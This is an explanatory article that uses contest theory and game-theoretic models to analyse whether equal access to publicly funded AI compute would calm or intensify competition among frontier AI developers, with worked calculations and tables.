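# Would equal access to public compute calm or intensify the AI race?

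## Public compute and the contest model of an AI race

Public compute is computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) that one or more governments pay for and open to users on stated terms. Several governments already fund some, chiefly for academic researchers, and others have proposed far larger schemes spanning many countries. Supporters usually argue that public compute is fair or that it helps science. Equal access could also affect the AI race, in which companies and states spend heavily to be first with the most capable systems, but it is unclear whether equal access would calm or intensify that race.

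Cheap or free public compute gives the most help to those who have the least, so it makes the rivals more equal. It may also make private spending matter less, because some of the compute that decides the outcome no longer comes out of the rivals' own budgets. Economists who study contests, in which each side spends to raise its chance of a prize and cannot recover the spending, usually find that more equal rivals try harder. They often find that rivals ease off when spending does less to decide the winner. Whether public compute calms or intensifies the race depends on which effect is larger and on what counts as calm.

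### Compute and the ways of sharing it

Compute comes from specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train models near the highest current capability, buy so much of it because extra compute has reliably produced better models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point to "scaling laws", the regular pattern by which a model's errors fall as its size, data and training compute grow. More compute also lets researchers try more ideas. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a developer's compute among serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safety, so compute used for one is unavailable for the others.

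Compute is harder to share than the other technical ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip running one user's calculation cannot run another's at the same time. To share compute, a government therefore has to divide what it has or buy more.

National research resources give academics and small firms time on publicly funded machines. Subsidies for processor hours at commercial cloud providers are quicker to set up, though Sastry and colleagues warn that these subsidies can strengthen the largest providers. International consortia, often called "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics laboratory, would pool money for one large computing cluster. The terms of access also vary. A discount lowers the price of each further unit of compute. An allotment provides a fixed quantity of compute for free, and users pay the market price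 for any more. In a joint project, members develop AI together on shared compute and share the results.

### The contest model

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, list advertising, lawsuits, lobbying, wars and technology races among the rivalries that economists have modelled as contests. The simplest version has two rivals. A leader buys x₁ units of compute and a laggard buys x₂, and they compete for a prize worth 1, so that every cost is a fraction of the prize. A contest success function is the formula that turns both purchases into each rival's chance of winning. The most common one carries the name of Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study lobbying:

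chance that rival i wins = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)

The exponent r, or the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. If one rival buys twice as much as the other, its chance of winning depends on r. At r = 0, both terms equal 1 however much each rival buys, so each has a 1/2 chance. At r = 1, the bigger buyer wins with chance 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. At r = 2, its chance rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 4/5. As r grows without limit, the bigger buyer's chance approaches 1, however small its lead. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, call the same quantity "discriminatory power", and Jia and colleagues describe a contest with a low exponent as noisy, meaning that luck outweighs effort.

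It is hard to say what r would be for AI. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that a system's performance rises as a power of the compute behind it, and that each rival's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's performance. If the rivals are otherwise alike, r is the exponent on compute. In one of their examples the exponent is one half, so if there are two rivals, the one with twice as much compute wins about 59% of the time (calculated from their formula). Diminishing returns to compute would therefore make the race less decisive. But the one half is an assumption, and decisiveness also depends on the market, since arriving first matters less if customers can easily switch to a later model.

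Whether equal gifts of compute even out the odds also depends partly on the formula used. In the Tullock form, only the ratio of efforts counts. Gan uses a different form, in which only the gap between arrival dates counts and each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds by the same factor. As an illustrative calculation, not a published result, suppose two rivals hold 2 units and 1 unit of compute and each receives 1 more unit free. In the Tullock form with r = 1, the leader's chance of winning drops from 2/3 to 3/5. If only the gap in compute counted, that chance would stay the same.

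The cost ratio, k, is what a unit of usable compute costs the laggard, divided by what it costs the leader. If k = 2, the laggard pays twice as much. Costs differ partly because some developers own their data centres while most rent from cloud companies, and because export controls can make chips scarcer and more expensive for particular countries. Skill also matters, since a team without engineers who can run a large cluster gets less usable compute for its money. Levelling is any measure that brings k closer to 1.

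How much does each rival buy? Economists answer by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of purchases from which neither rival could gain by changing its own purchase alone. Each keeps buying until one more unit would raise its chance of winning by exactly what the unit costs. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, solve a two-player contest of this kind for rivals whose efforts are unequally effective, which comes to the same thing as unequal prices. In the notation used here, with the leader's price set at 1:

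money each rival spends = r·kʳ / (1 + kʳ)²

leader's chance of winning = kʳ / (1 + kʳ)

Both rivals spend the same amount of money, but the leader gets k times as much compute for it. For example, if k = 2 and r = 1, each rival spends 2/9 of the prize and the leader wins with probability 2/3, so its expected gain is 2/3 − 2/9, or about 0.44 of the prize. If the leader halved its spending, its probability of winning would fall to 1/2 and its expected gain to about 0.39. If it spent 50% more, its probability of winning would rise to 3/4, but its expected gain would fall to about 0.42. The laggard's expected gain is 1/9, which it cannot raise by changing its spending either.

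For a given r within the range where the formulas hold, spending is highest at k = 1 and falls as k moves away from 1. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) summarises the theory of this discouragement effect, in which the weaker side cuts its effort because it is unlikely to win, and the stronger side expects this and cuts its effort too.

The formulas hold only up to a certain level of decisiveness, r. Häfner and Nöldeke show that the equilibrium exists when r is at most 1 + 1/kʳ, which is 2 for equal rivals but only about 1.38 when k = 2. Above that limit, the laggard would lose money on average and would rather buy nothing. The leader would then buy almost nothing, which would tempt the laggard back in, so no fixed pair of purchases is stable. For rivals who compete on several fronts at once, Fan and colleagues can guarantee a single stable outcome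 only over a narrower range of r. Analyzing a race that is both very unequal and very decisive therefore requires other methods.

Public compute can enter this model in two places. A discount for the laggard lowers k. An allotment for everyone leaves r unchanged but adds free compute to both rivals' totals, so each privately bought unit changes the odds less. Gan works out an extreme case of this second change, in which every developer immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. No developer can get ahead, so speed is no longer rewarded. Shared compute alone has a much weaker effect, because its users share an input and may keep their findings private.

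### What "calm" could mean

A calmer race could mean less private spending, less total compute devoted to the race, a slower leader, or a lower chance of disaster. A policy can achieve one of these without the others.

Private spending on compute and total compute need not change together. Suppose a government halves the price of compute for both rivals. The cost ratio stays the same, so by the formula above each rival spends as much of its own money as before and buys twice the compute (illustrative calculation). If the government instead gives a rival free units of compute, the rival may buy that many fewer, so private spending falls while total compute stays the same.

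The leader's speed is a separate matter, because progress is not proportional to compute. Gan models a "takeoff period" that runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If a developer in this model cuts the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 50% to 25%, the period lengthens only from 18 months to about 22, because research has diminishing returns and the stock of chips keeps growing. Total effort can also fall because a laggard gives up, without the leader slowing down.

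Gan reports research effort, time and danger separately for three competing developers, and also for contests half and twice as decisive (in his formula, the weight on a month's head start):

| Contest | Compute going to capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

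All the measures move in the same direction, but by very different proportions. Halving decisiveness removes more than four fifths of the research effort and adds less than a year. For the baseline row, Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the decisiveness that would make developers put half their compute into research. The baseline is therefore not a forecast, and the table is useful only for comparing rows, provided one accepts the rest of the model.

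Speed and danger can also move in opposite directions. When Gan requires every developer to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, they race harder, and research takes up all of the remaining 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above a critical size. Jensen and colleagues model speed and danger separately by letting each rival divide its compute between performance and safety. The Tullock contest has no such division, so it can show how much each rival spends, but a conclusion about danger needs a further assumption about how that spending affects safety.

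### What the model leaves out

Both rivals in the model choose once, simultaneously. Real developers watch each other for years and can match a rival's restraint or speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a steady rate, with disaster possible whenever capability exceeds safety. At intermediate levels of risk, safety progress and earnings, their model has one equilibrium in which the firms race and another in which they hold back. The firms' expectations of each other then matter, as well as prices and decisiveness. A single-round model also leaves no time for one rival to fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a two-player game in which unsafe moves brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but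 also a greater risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. As the title indicates, the state of the race affected how people played.

The contest model also leaves out secrecy. To work out the equilibrium, each rival has to know the other's costs and the value of r. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deployment. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that firms see at once when a rival stops, and varies how far each trusts the other to be rational. With low trust, both race until disaster strikes. With intermediate trust, either stopping immediately or racing to ruin can be an equilibrium. Openness may not always help. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work by Emery-Xu and co-authors in which revealing capabilities lowers risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where skimping on safety almost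 guarantees victory. Public compute could affect secrecy, since the operator of a shared cluster may learn something about what its users are training, but k and r do not include this effect.

The model also gives the loser nothing. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop racing keep earning from the technology they have already built, and in Gan's model every surviving developer keeps some value whether or not it wins the prize. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) use a number between 0 and 1 called enmity, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also uses to study pledges to share extreme AI profits. At an enmity of 0, a firm is as content with a rival's victory as with its own, while at 1 it regards a rival's victory as no better than disaster. The Tullock contest in which the loser gets nothing corresponds to an enmity of 1. If the loser instead received half of what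 the winner gets, only the other half would be worth competing for, and both rivals would spend half as much (illustrative calculation). A joint project that shares its results with every member would calm the race among those members partly by shrinking the prize in this way, even if k and r stayed the same.

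## The case that equal access intensifies racing

A discount on compute makes it cheaper for the laggard to compete but, unlike a joint project, leaves the prize unchanged. In the simplest version of the contest model, both rivals then buy more compute, even though the leader's own price has not changed. The case that equal access would speed up the AI race rests mainly on this result.

### What a discount for the laggard does to both rivals

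Take r = 1, so that each rival's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute. A unit costs the leader 1 and the laggard k. One more unit raises the leader's chance of winning by x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² and the laggard's by x₁/(x₁ + x₂)². Each rival stops buying when this gain has fallen to the price it pays:

leader: x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1

laggard: x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = k

Dividing the second equation by the first gives x₁ = k·x₂, so the leader buys k times as much compute as the laggard. Putting that back into either equation gives the purchases:

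leader's purchase = k / (1 + k)²

laggard's purchase = 1 / (1 + k)²

total = 1 / (1 + k)

These are Häfner and Nöldeke's spending formulas at r = 1, with spending measured in compute instead of money. The numerical examples that follow are illustrative, not published results.

If the laggard pays four times as much for compute as the leader (k = 4), the leader buys 0.16 units, the laggard buys 0.04, and the leader wins with probability 80%. If a government subsidy then lowers the laggard's price to 1, the same as the leader's, both buy 0.25 units. Total compute rises from 0.20 to 0.50, and the leader buys 56% more even though it receives no subsidy.

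If the leader kept its purchase at 0.16 after the discount, the laggard would raise its own from 0.04 to 0.24, and the leader's chance of winning would drop from 80% to 40%. A little more compute would then be worth one and a half times its price to the leader, so it would buy more. Before the discount, it had no reason to buy more because its chance of winning was already high and extra compute could add little. The discount therefore removes the discouragement effect that had made both rivals hold back.

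The leader's expected gain also falls, from 0.64 of the prize to 0.25, while the laggard's rises from 0.04 to 0.25. A frontier developer could therefore oppose equal access and still respond to it by building faster.

Smaller discounts have much of the same effect on the leader:

| Laggard's price per unit | Leader buys | Laggard buys | Total compute | Leader's chance of winning | Public bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
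| 4 (no discount) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 80% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.22 |
| 1 (equal prices) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 |

Cutting the laggard's price from 4 to 2 raises the leader's purchase by about 70% as much as equalizing prices would, at less than a third of the public cost. The leader buys the most when prices are equal. If the government cut the laggard's price below the leader's, to 0.5, the leader would reduce its purchase to 0.22 units, but the laggard would buy 0.44 and the total would keep rising.

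### Who pays, and whether the compute exists

The public bill in the table assumes that the laggard's higher cost is real, so each unit of usable compute it receives uses up resources worth 4. At equal prices, the laggard pays 0.25 for its compute and the government pays the other 0.75. The leader spends another 0.25, bringing the total to 1.25 to decide who gets a prize worth 1. A government would consider this worthwhile only if it valued the extra research for its own sake or valued one winner much more than another.

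Some of the laggard's handicap may instead come from weak bargaining power, which would make levelling much cheaper. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes established suppliers that require multiyear contracts and larger down payments, which small companies can rarely afford. Some startups have turned to unreliable providers with poor security. Liam Fedus runs Periodic Labs, a startup that applies AI to scientific discovery and has joined a pool of compute buyers organised by the company Amp. In The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026), he attributes the pool's value to collective bargaining, because data-centre operators take a large group of customers more seriously than a single startup. If a public body could get the leader's price in the same way and pass it on, k would fall to 1 with almost no subsidy,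 and the two rivals would still raise their purchases to 0.25 each. Neither report gives the extra amount small developers pay per usable unit, so k = 4 remains an assumption.

The model also assumes that both rivals can buy as much compute as they like at a constant price, which is not true of the 2026 market. According to Hindustan Times, the hourly price of Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, and Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, says that suppliers have cancelled announced data centres or built much smaller ones. If total compute cannot rise above 0.20 units and both rivals pay the same price, their extra demand drives that price up to 2.5 and each gets 0.10 units. The leader now spends 0.25 of the prize instead of 0.16 but gets less compute than before. During a shortage, a discount for the laggard can therefore intensify the race, measured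 by spending, while slowing the leader down. The rivals can make the larger purchases in the table only after chipmakers and data-centre builders have had time to expand.

### When the highest spender always wins

The effect is much larger if the contest is very decisive. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) describes this as an auction in which all bidders bid at once, everyone forfeits their bid and the highest bidder gets the item. It mentions research and development races among the model's uses. *Caps on Political Lobbying* applies the same model to campaign money and also credits earlier work by Hillman and Riley (1989).

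r is now far above the limit for a stable pair of purchases, so in equilibrium each rival chooses its purchase at random from a probability distribution.

At k = 4 the laggard will never buy more than 0.25 units, because 0.25 units at a price of 4 cost the whole prize, so the leader has no need to buy more than that either. In equilibrium the leader picks a quantity between 0 and 0.25 at random, with every quantity equally likely, so it buys 0.125 on average. The laggard buys nothing three-quarters of the time and otherwise picks from the same range in the same way, so it buys about 0.03 on average. Total compute averages about 0.16.

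Neither rival can do better by buying a different amount. If the laggard buys x units, it wins with probability 4x and pays 4x, so it breaks even at any quantity in the range. If the leader buys x units, it wins with probability 3/4 + x and pays x, so its expected gain is 3/4 at any quantity in the range. Buying more than 0.25 units would only add to its costs.

If a discount then brings k to 1, each rival picks an amount anywhere between 0 and 1 and buys 0.5 on average. Expected total compute rises from about 0.16 to 1, and the leader's average purchase quadruples. Together, the two rivals spend the full value of the prize on average, so neither expects to gain.

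The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on r. In the example from Jensen and colleagues, where r is one half, the same discount from k = 4 to k = 1 raises the leader's purchase only from 0.11 to 0.125, about 12%. Total compute still rises by 80%, but nearly all of the increase comes from the laggard. To worry that the leader will speed up, one has to believe that a lead in compute matters much more than it does in that example.

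### Why removing the leader can raise total effort

A dominant rival can discourage others so much that total spending in a contest would be higher without it. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) found this in a model of lobbying in *Rigging the lobbying process*. Lobbyists who lose do not get their campaign contributions back, so lobbying works like an all-pay auction. A politician who wants to raise the most money may do best by excluding the lobbyists who value the favour most, because those who remain are more evenly matched and bid more.

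Suppose three AI developers pay 1, 4 and 5 for a unit of compute. While the developer paying 1 takes part, the one paying 5 stays out because it cannot expect to cover its costs, and expected total compute is about 0.16. If a regulator bars the developer paying 1, the other two compete on nearly equal terms. They buy 0.10 and 0.08 units on average, for a total of 0.18, which is 15% more than when the lowest-cost developer took part.

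But the frontier does not speed up in this example. The largest single purchase averages about 0.135 with the leader and 0.127 without it. Barring the leader also no longer raises total compute when the contest is less decisive. At r = 1, it would cut the total from 0.20 to 0.11.

*Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, notes that the original result applies to bidders who know how much each of them values the prize, and that it depends critically on an assumption about the politician. No one in the AI race has the politician's role of deciding who may bid and collecting the bids. A public compute programme that turns away the largest companies also leaves them in the race, because they can keep buying their own chips. It only strengthens their rivals, which levels the contest. The exclusion result still supports the argument for intensification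 in one respect, because it shows how much effort an unequal contest can suppress.

### A literature that usually wants more effort

Economists worked out most of this theory for other purposes. *Effort Levels in Contests with Two Asymmetric Players* (Baik 1994) studies how the efforts of two unequal contestants change with their relative strength. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti 1999) solves the Tullock contest for rivals who value the prize differently. *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley 2005) extends the analysis to larger groups of unequal rivals and to other success functions. Franke and co-authors later found that an organiser who wants the most total effort should weight the contestants' efforts in favour of the weaker ones.

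Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, survey research on contests between unequal competitors. They list low effort among the undesirable results of unequal ability, and treat levelling as a remedy. For example, golf gives its best players a handicap, and racing authorities make favoured horses carry extra weight, to make the competition more exciting. In many of the models they survey, a designer sets the rules to maximise total effort.

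That assumption matters when the theory is applied to AI, because levelling, which helps a sports league by increasing effort, could work against a government that wants a slower race. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that maximising effort is not always good for society, and they give corruption and wasted resources as cases where it is "highly questionable". They also note that some real contests, such as wars, have no designer. A government that offers public compute has only some of a designer's control. It can change some rivals' costs, but it does not set the prize or choose who competes, and it has little control over rivals in other countries.

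The survey also cites Mealem and Nitzan, who distinguish four ways to even out a Tullock contest. The organiser can change what the prize is worth to each contestant, multiply a contestant's effort, add to that effort as a head start, or change how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. A discount multiplies effort, since the same money buys more compute. An allotment is closer to a head start, so the calculations for a discount do not apply to it.

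The prediction that inequality lowers effort also has exceptions. Brox and Goller cite several theoretical papers in which more unequal contestants exert more effort in total. In their own data from professional darts, weaker players did worse against much stronger opponents, as expected, but the stronger players did slightly better, although in theory they should have eased off. If leading AI developers behave like the stronger players, they already work hard when far ahead, and equal access would mainly increase the laggards' effort.

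### Supporters who want a closer race

Some campaigners for wider access to compute want more competition and expect wider access to produce it. Anjney Midha, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, founded Amp to buy spare capacity from data-centre operators and share it with startups and universities. In The Star he accuses the wealthiest companies of "hoarding the infrastructure for themselves". Amp has raised more than $1.3 billion. Its members may contribute data or models to the pool as well as money, or train models together.

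Midha also co-founded National Compute, which is building a similar network for researchers, companies and government agencies. In October 2026 the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying a report by Politico, quoted him as saying that there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this would require lower barriers to entry and better access to compute. National Compute aims to assemble 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and has lined up 750 megawatts. Private and institutional investors fund it, so it is not public compute. But the company planned to give $100 million of computing credits to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. Credits that a government hands out to researchers come close to public compute.

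New competitors add little to total compute if they pay much more for it than the leader. With r = 1 and more than two rivals, total compute equals the number of active rivals minus one, divided by the sum of their prices. If one leader pays 1 and a thousand startups each pay 4, total compute is 0.25, only slightly above the 0.20 with a single laggard, and the leader buys 0.19 instead of 0.16. If all 1,001 companies paid 1, total compute would be almost 1, but each would buy only about 0.001.

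Midha's plan, taken literally, would increase the total spent on the race and shrink the largest projects. The leader speeds up most when levelling produces a few close rivals. Four equal developers would each buy 0.19 units, more than the 0.16 that the leader bought at k = 4 against one laggard. Five would each buy exactly 0.16, and six or more would each buy less. These figures assume that a thousand small projects can compete with one large one, which is doubtful if frontier models need a minimum cluster size.

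American politicians make a similar argument about competition between countries. The CREATE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would make permanent in law the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers and students access to compute, data and models. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* quotes Todd Young, a Republican sponsor, as saying, "The United States cannot cede leadership in AI development to China". Cory Booker, a Democratic sponsor, doesn't want AI research to be shaped only by a few large companies. Martin Heinrich, another sponsor, hopes to speed up American innovation but adds that the technology needs safeguards. Darío Gil, the official in charge of the Genesis Mission, is equally explicit about the rivalry with China. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending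 Headwinds*, reports that Gil warned that the United States must not fall behind in scientific discovery with AI and complained that the government lacks the supercomputing capacity for it.

Young's aim and Booker's have different effects in the contest model. Booker wants to narrow a gap between American organisations, which is levelling. If the United States is already ahead of China, Young wants to widen a gap between countries. Suppose a unit of compute costs the leading country 1 and the following country 2, and a programme halves the leading country's cost. The leader's compute rises from 0.22 to 0.32, and the follower's falls from 0.11 to 0.08 because it has less hope of winning. Total compute still rises, from 0.33 to 0.40. So public compute can raise total effort even when it makes the rivals less equal, because it makes compute cheaper for the rival that uses the most.

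Politicians' and founders' stated aims are weak evidence about effects, since promising to win a race is also a good way to get funding. The leading companies do not seem to see the Genesis Mission as a threat. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists pledges of $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, alongside $100 million from Amp. In the contest model, a leader loses most of its expected gain when a laggard catches up, so it would have little reason to help one. The companies may expect the scientists who receive these resources to become customers rather than competitors.

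## The case that equal access calms racing

Public compute could calm the race by making private spending matter less, shrinking the winner's prize, or bringing rivals close enough that they could hold back together. Each of these effects depends on different conditions. The argument that public compute would intensify the race rests on the assumption that its only effect is to lower costs for whoever is behind.

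### When private spending buys less

If two rivals pay the same price for compute (k = 1), Häfner and Nöldeke's formula simplifies to r/4, so each rival spends a quarter of the prize when r = 1 and an eighth when r = 1/2. Halving decisiveness (r) halves spending because an extra unit of compute moves the odds half as much. This is true in larger groups too, since a lemma in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) on the expected gain of each of n equal rivals implies that each spends r(n − 1)/n² of the prize.

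For two equal competitors, this rule holds only up to r = 2, where together they spend the whole prize. At any higher r, their expected gain is zero by the lemma, so they still spend the whole prize on average. A policy that lowered r from 8 to 4 would not reduce that spending. The case for intensification is strongest when the contest is very decisive, which is also when a modest cut in decisiveness reduces spending least.

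Governments do not set r. The closest they can come is an allotment. Amegashie (2006), in *A contest success function with a tractable noise parameter*, proposed a variant of Tullock's formula for studying luck as opposed to effort, which adds a fixed amount to each side's effort. That amount can also stand for an allotment of A free units. With r = 1:

chance that rival 1 wins = (x₁ + A) / (x₁ + x₂ + 2A)

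Each of two equal rivals now stops buying when its purchased and free compute total 0.25 units. If A = 0.10, each buys 0.15 instead of 0.25 (illustrative calculation). Without free compute, cutting decisiveness by 40%, to r = 0.6, would reduce private spending by the same amount. Total compute does not fall, though, because each rival still ends up with 0.25 units. An allotment above 0.25 units would end private purchases and raise total compute.

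In Gan's model, a gift that brought every developer's arrival forward by a month would leave the odds unchanged. An allotment could still weaken the incentive to spend, because research has diminishing returns. Devoting one more percentage point of compute to capability research saves a developer about 0.25 months if it already devotes a quarter of its compute to that research, but only 0.11 months if it devotes half (calculated from his formula). A developer with twice as much research compute therefore saves less than half as much time with each further unit.

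Making the contest less decisive saves unequal rivals less than equal ones. At k = 4, halving r from 1 to 1/2 cuts each rival's spending only from 0.16 of the prize to 0.11, because the laggard has a better chance of winning and so holds back less. Replacing an all-pay auction with a less decisive contest can even raise spending. At k = 4, each rival spends an average of 0.125 of the prize in the auction and 0.16 at r = 1.

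### When free alternatives shrink the prize

In the Tullock contest, a smaller prize reduces both rivals' spending in proportion, however unequal the rivals are. Widely available AI could shrink the prize, since customers will not pay much for a system that is only slightly better than a free one.

Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata (2024), applies this reasoning to open models, which anyone can download and run, in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*. She assumes that a single company trains closed models for profit, that its n customers are all alike, and that running a model costs little compared with the revenue. Let f(x) be what a customer would pay per day for a model that cost x to train. If the best free model cost x and the company's model cost y, each customer will pay at most the difference in value:

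revenue over m days = n·m·(f(y) − f(x))

A better free model reduces this revenue, so the company has less reason to train a closed model in the first place. But if the company already has a closed model, an upgrade that costs z would bring in an extra n·m·(f(z) − f(y)), which does not depend on x. A free model that stays behind the company's current model therefore has no effect on the incentive to upgrade.

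A company has less incentive to upgrade its model when a free model is about to overtake the current one. Suppose a customer values today's free model at $1 a day, the company's model at $3 and the upgrade at $4, and the company can charge the difference between its model's value and the free model's. Over 100 days, the upgrade brings in an extra $100 per customer. If a free model worth $3.50 a day will appear after 50 days, the company would earn $100 per customer without the upgrade and $175 with it, so the upgrade adds only $75.

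jessicata concludes that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or do nothing. For public compute the distinction between the two matters a great deal, because frontier developers already have models and compete by upgrading them. To weaken that competition, users of public compute would have to release free models that overtake the developers' current ones, which takes a lot of compute and a willingness to publish.

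She lists several things her model leaves out, including the possibility that open models make closed ones easier to train. It also leaves out competition among closed developers, although she expects that price-cutting would further weaken the incentive to race. Commenters on *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* also objected that startup founders tend to overrate their chances, so poor profit prospects would take a long time to slow them down. Another objection was that a company that wants to keep the best open model may release its next one sooner when a rival publishes a good one.

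The most serious objection in the comments concerns governments. A government that thinks it is too far behind to compete may change its mind once its researchers have learned from an open model, and then spend much more. Governments also care less about profit than companies do. If a government believes that the first country to gain a large enough lead will dominate the others, cheap AI services do not make winning less valuable.

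The prize for winning would be smaller if the winner's lead did not last. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that states have more reason to race when a model's weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training it, are better protected from theft. If a rival state can steal the winner's weights, winning is worth less and losing is not as bad. By the same reasoning, publishing the most advanced models would calm a race between states, but publishing older models would not, and could bring another country into the race. The smaller-prize argument is therefore more convincing for companies than for governments.

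### When level rivals can hold back together

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). The safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. If the more capable firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may rise the further above it the firm is. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks, by a smaller proportion, as its rival's capability grows.

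In what they call the pacing profile, firms that are level behave alike:

- Below the threshold, both develop at full speed.
- At the threshold, both advance at speed g, so neither takes any risk.
- Moderately above it, both pause until safety catches up.
- Far above it, both race, because waiting would cost too much.

In this model, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may wait for it, race for a while before waiting, or race forever. The two firms can therefore pause together only once they are level, which is the model's best support for the view that equal access calms racing. However, the risk depends only on the more capable firm, so a laggard catching up with a paused leader adds no danger, and the leader's willingness to wait is what matters.

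That depends on what the leader expects to happen afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that will never stop racing earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races immediately and 0.3396 if it slows down, so it races. In the same example, two level firms at the threshold each earn 0.40 if they pace forever and about 0.345 if they race (calculated from the paper's formulas). A leader might give up its lead for the higher earnings, but only if it trusts the laggard to slow down once they are level.

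Pacing fails when disaster is unlikely. Either firm can break away and race, and it then faces the same danger as if both were racing and earns at least as much. Joint pacing must therefore be worth more to each firm than a joint race, which it is not if the risk is small compared with the profit from faster growth. The exact limits use the effective hazard λ, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual risks. If a unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α and a unit of its rival's lowers it at rate β, the possibilities are:

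| Effective hazard | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not pacing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

In the example above, the hazard of 0.9 lies between the limits of 0.5 and 1, so both outcomes are possible, and two firms that are exactly level may still race forever. A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has the same pattern. Each player either always develops safely or never does. If unsafe players lose everything with a probability below about 0.52, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. Above about 0.92, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe, and between those values either outcome is an equilibrium.

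Hidden capabilities make pacing harder because they delay the rival's response. A firm that breaks the pace can race unobserved until it deploys its new systems, and it keeps its lead even if its rival races from then on. A longer delay gives it a larger lead and a stronger temptation to break the pace. If the risk is intermediate and stays below the upper limit however far the firms advance, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. If the effective hazard is above the upper limit, pacing can last however long the delay is.

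Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, and they name METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The operator of a public cluster could do the same, but only for training on its own machines. A developer with private data centres could do its secret work there.

The model does not include compute prices. Development costs nothing, and both firms have the same top speed, so a laggard can catch up only when the leader slows down. If public compute made the laggard faster, the leader might give up less by waiting, since it would lose its lead anyway, or it might race harder to extend the lead while it could. The model does support reserving public compute for safety research, which a government could do without making anyone equal, because pacing is easier to sustain when the safety threshold rises faster.

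### What a month of delay is worth

Gan puts numbers on the incentives of developers that are already equal. He asks how much safer one more month of takeoff would have to make the world before a developer would accept it, and calls the answer the "hurdle":

hurdle = N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

The symbols have their own meanings here:

- N is the number of developers, which is 3 in the baseline.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the amount by which a developer values a payoff less if it comes a month later. It is 0.25%, and it has nothing to do with decisiveness.
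- κ is the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates, so it plays the part that decisiveness plays in the Tullock formula. At its baseline value of 0.075, a month's head start raises a developer's odds against a rival by about 8%, and a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5.
- π is the winner's prize as a share of everything the developers together stand to gain. It is 0.5, so the prize is worth as much as what the three surviving developers keep whether or not they win.

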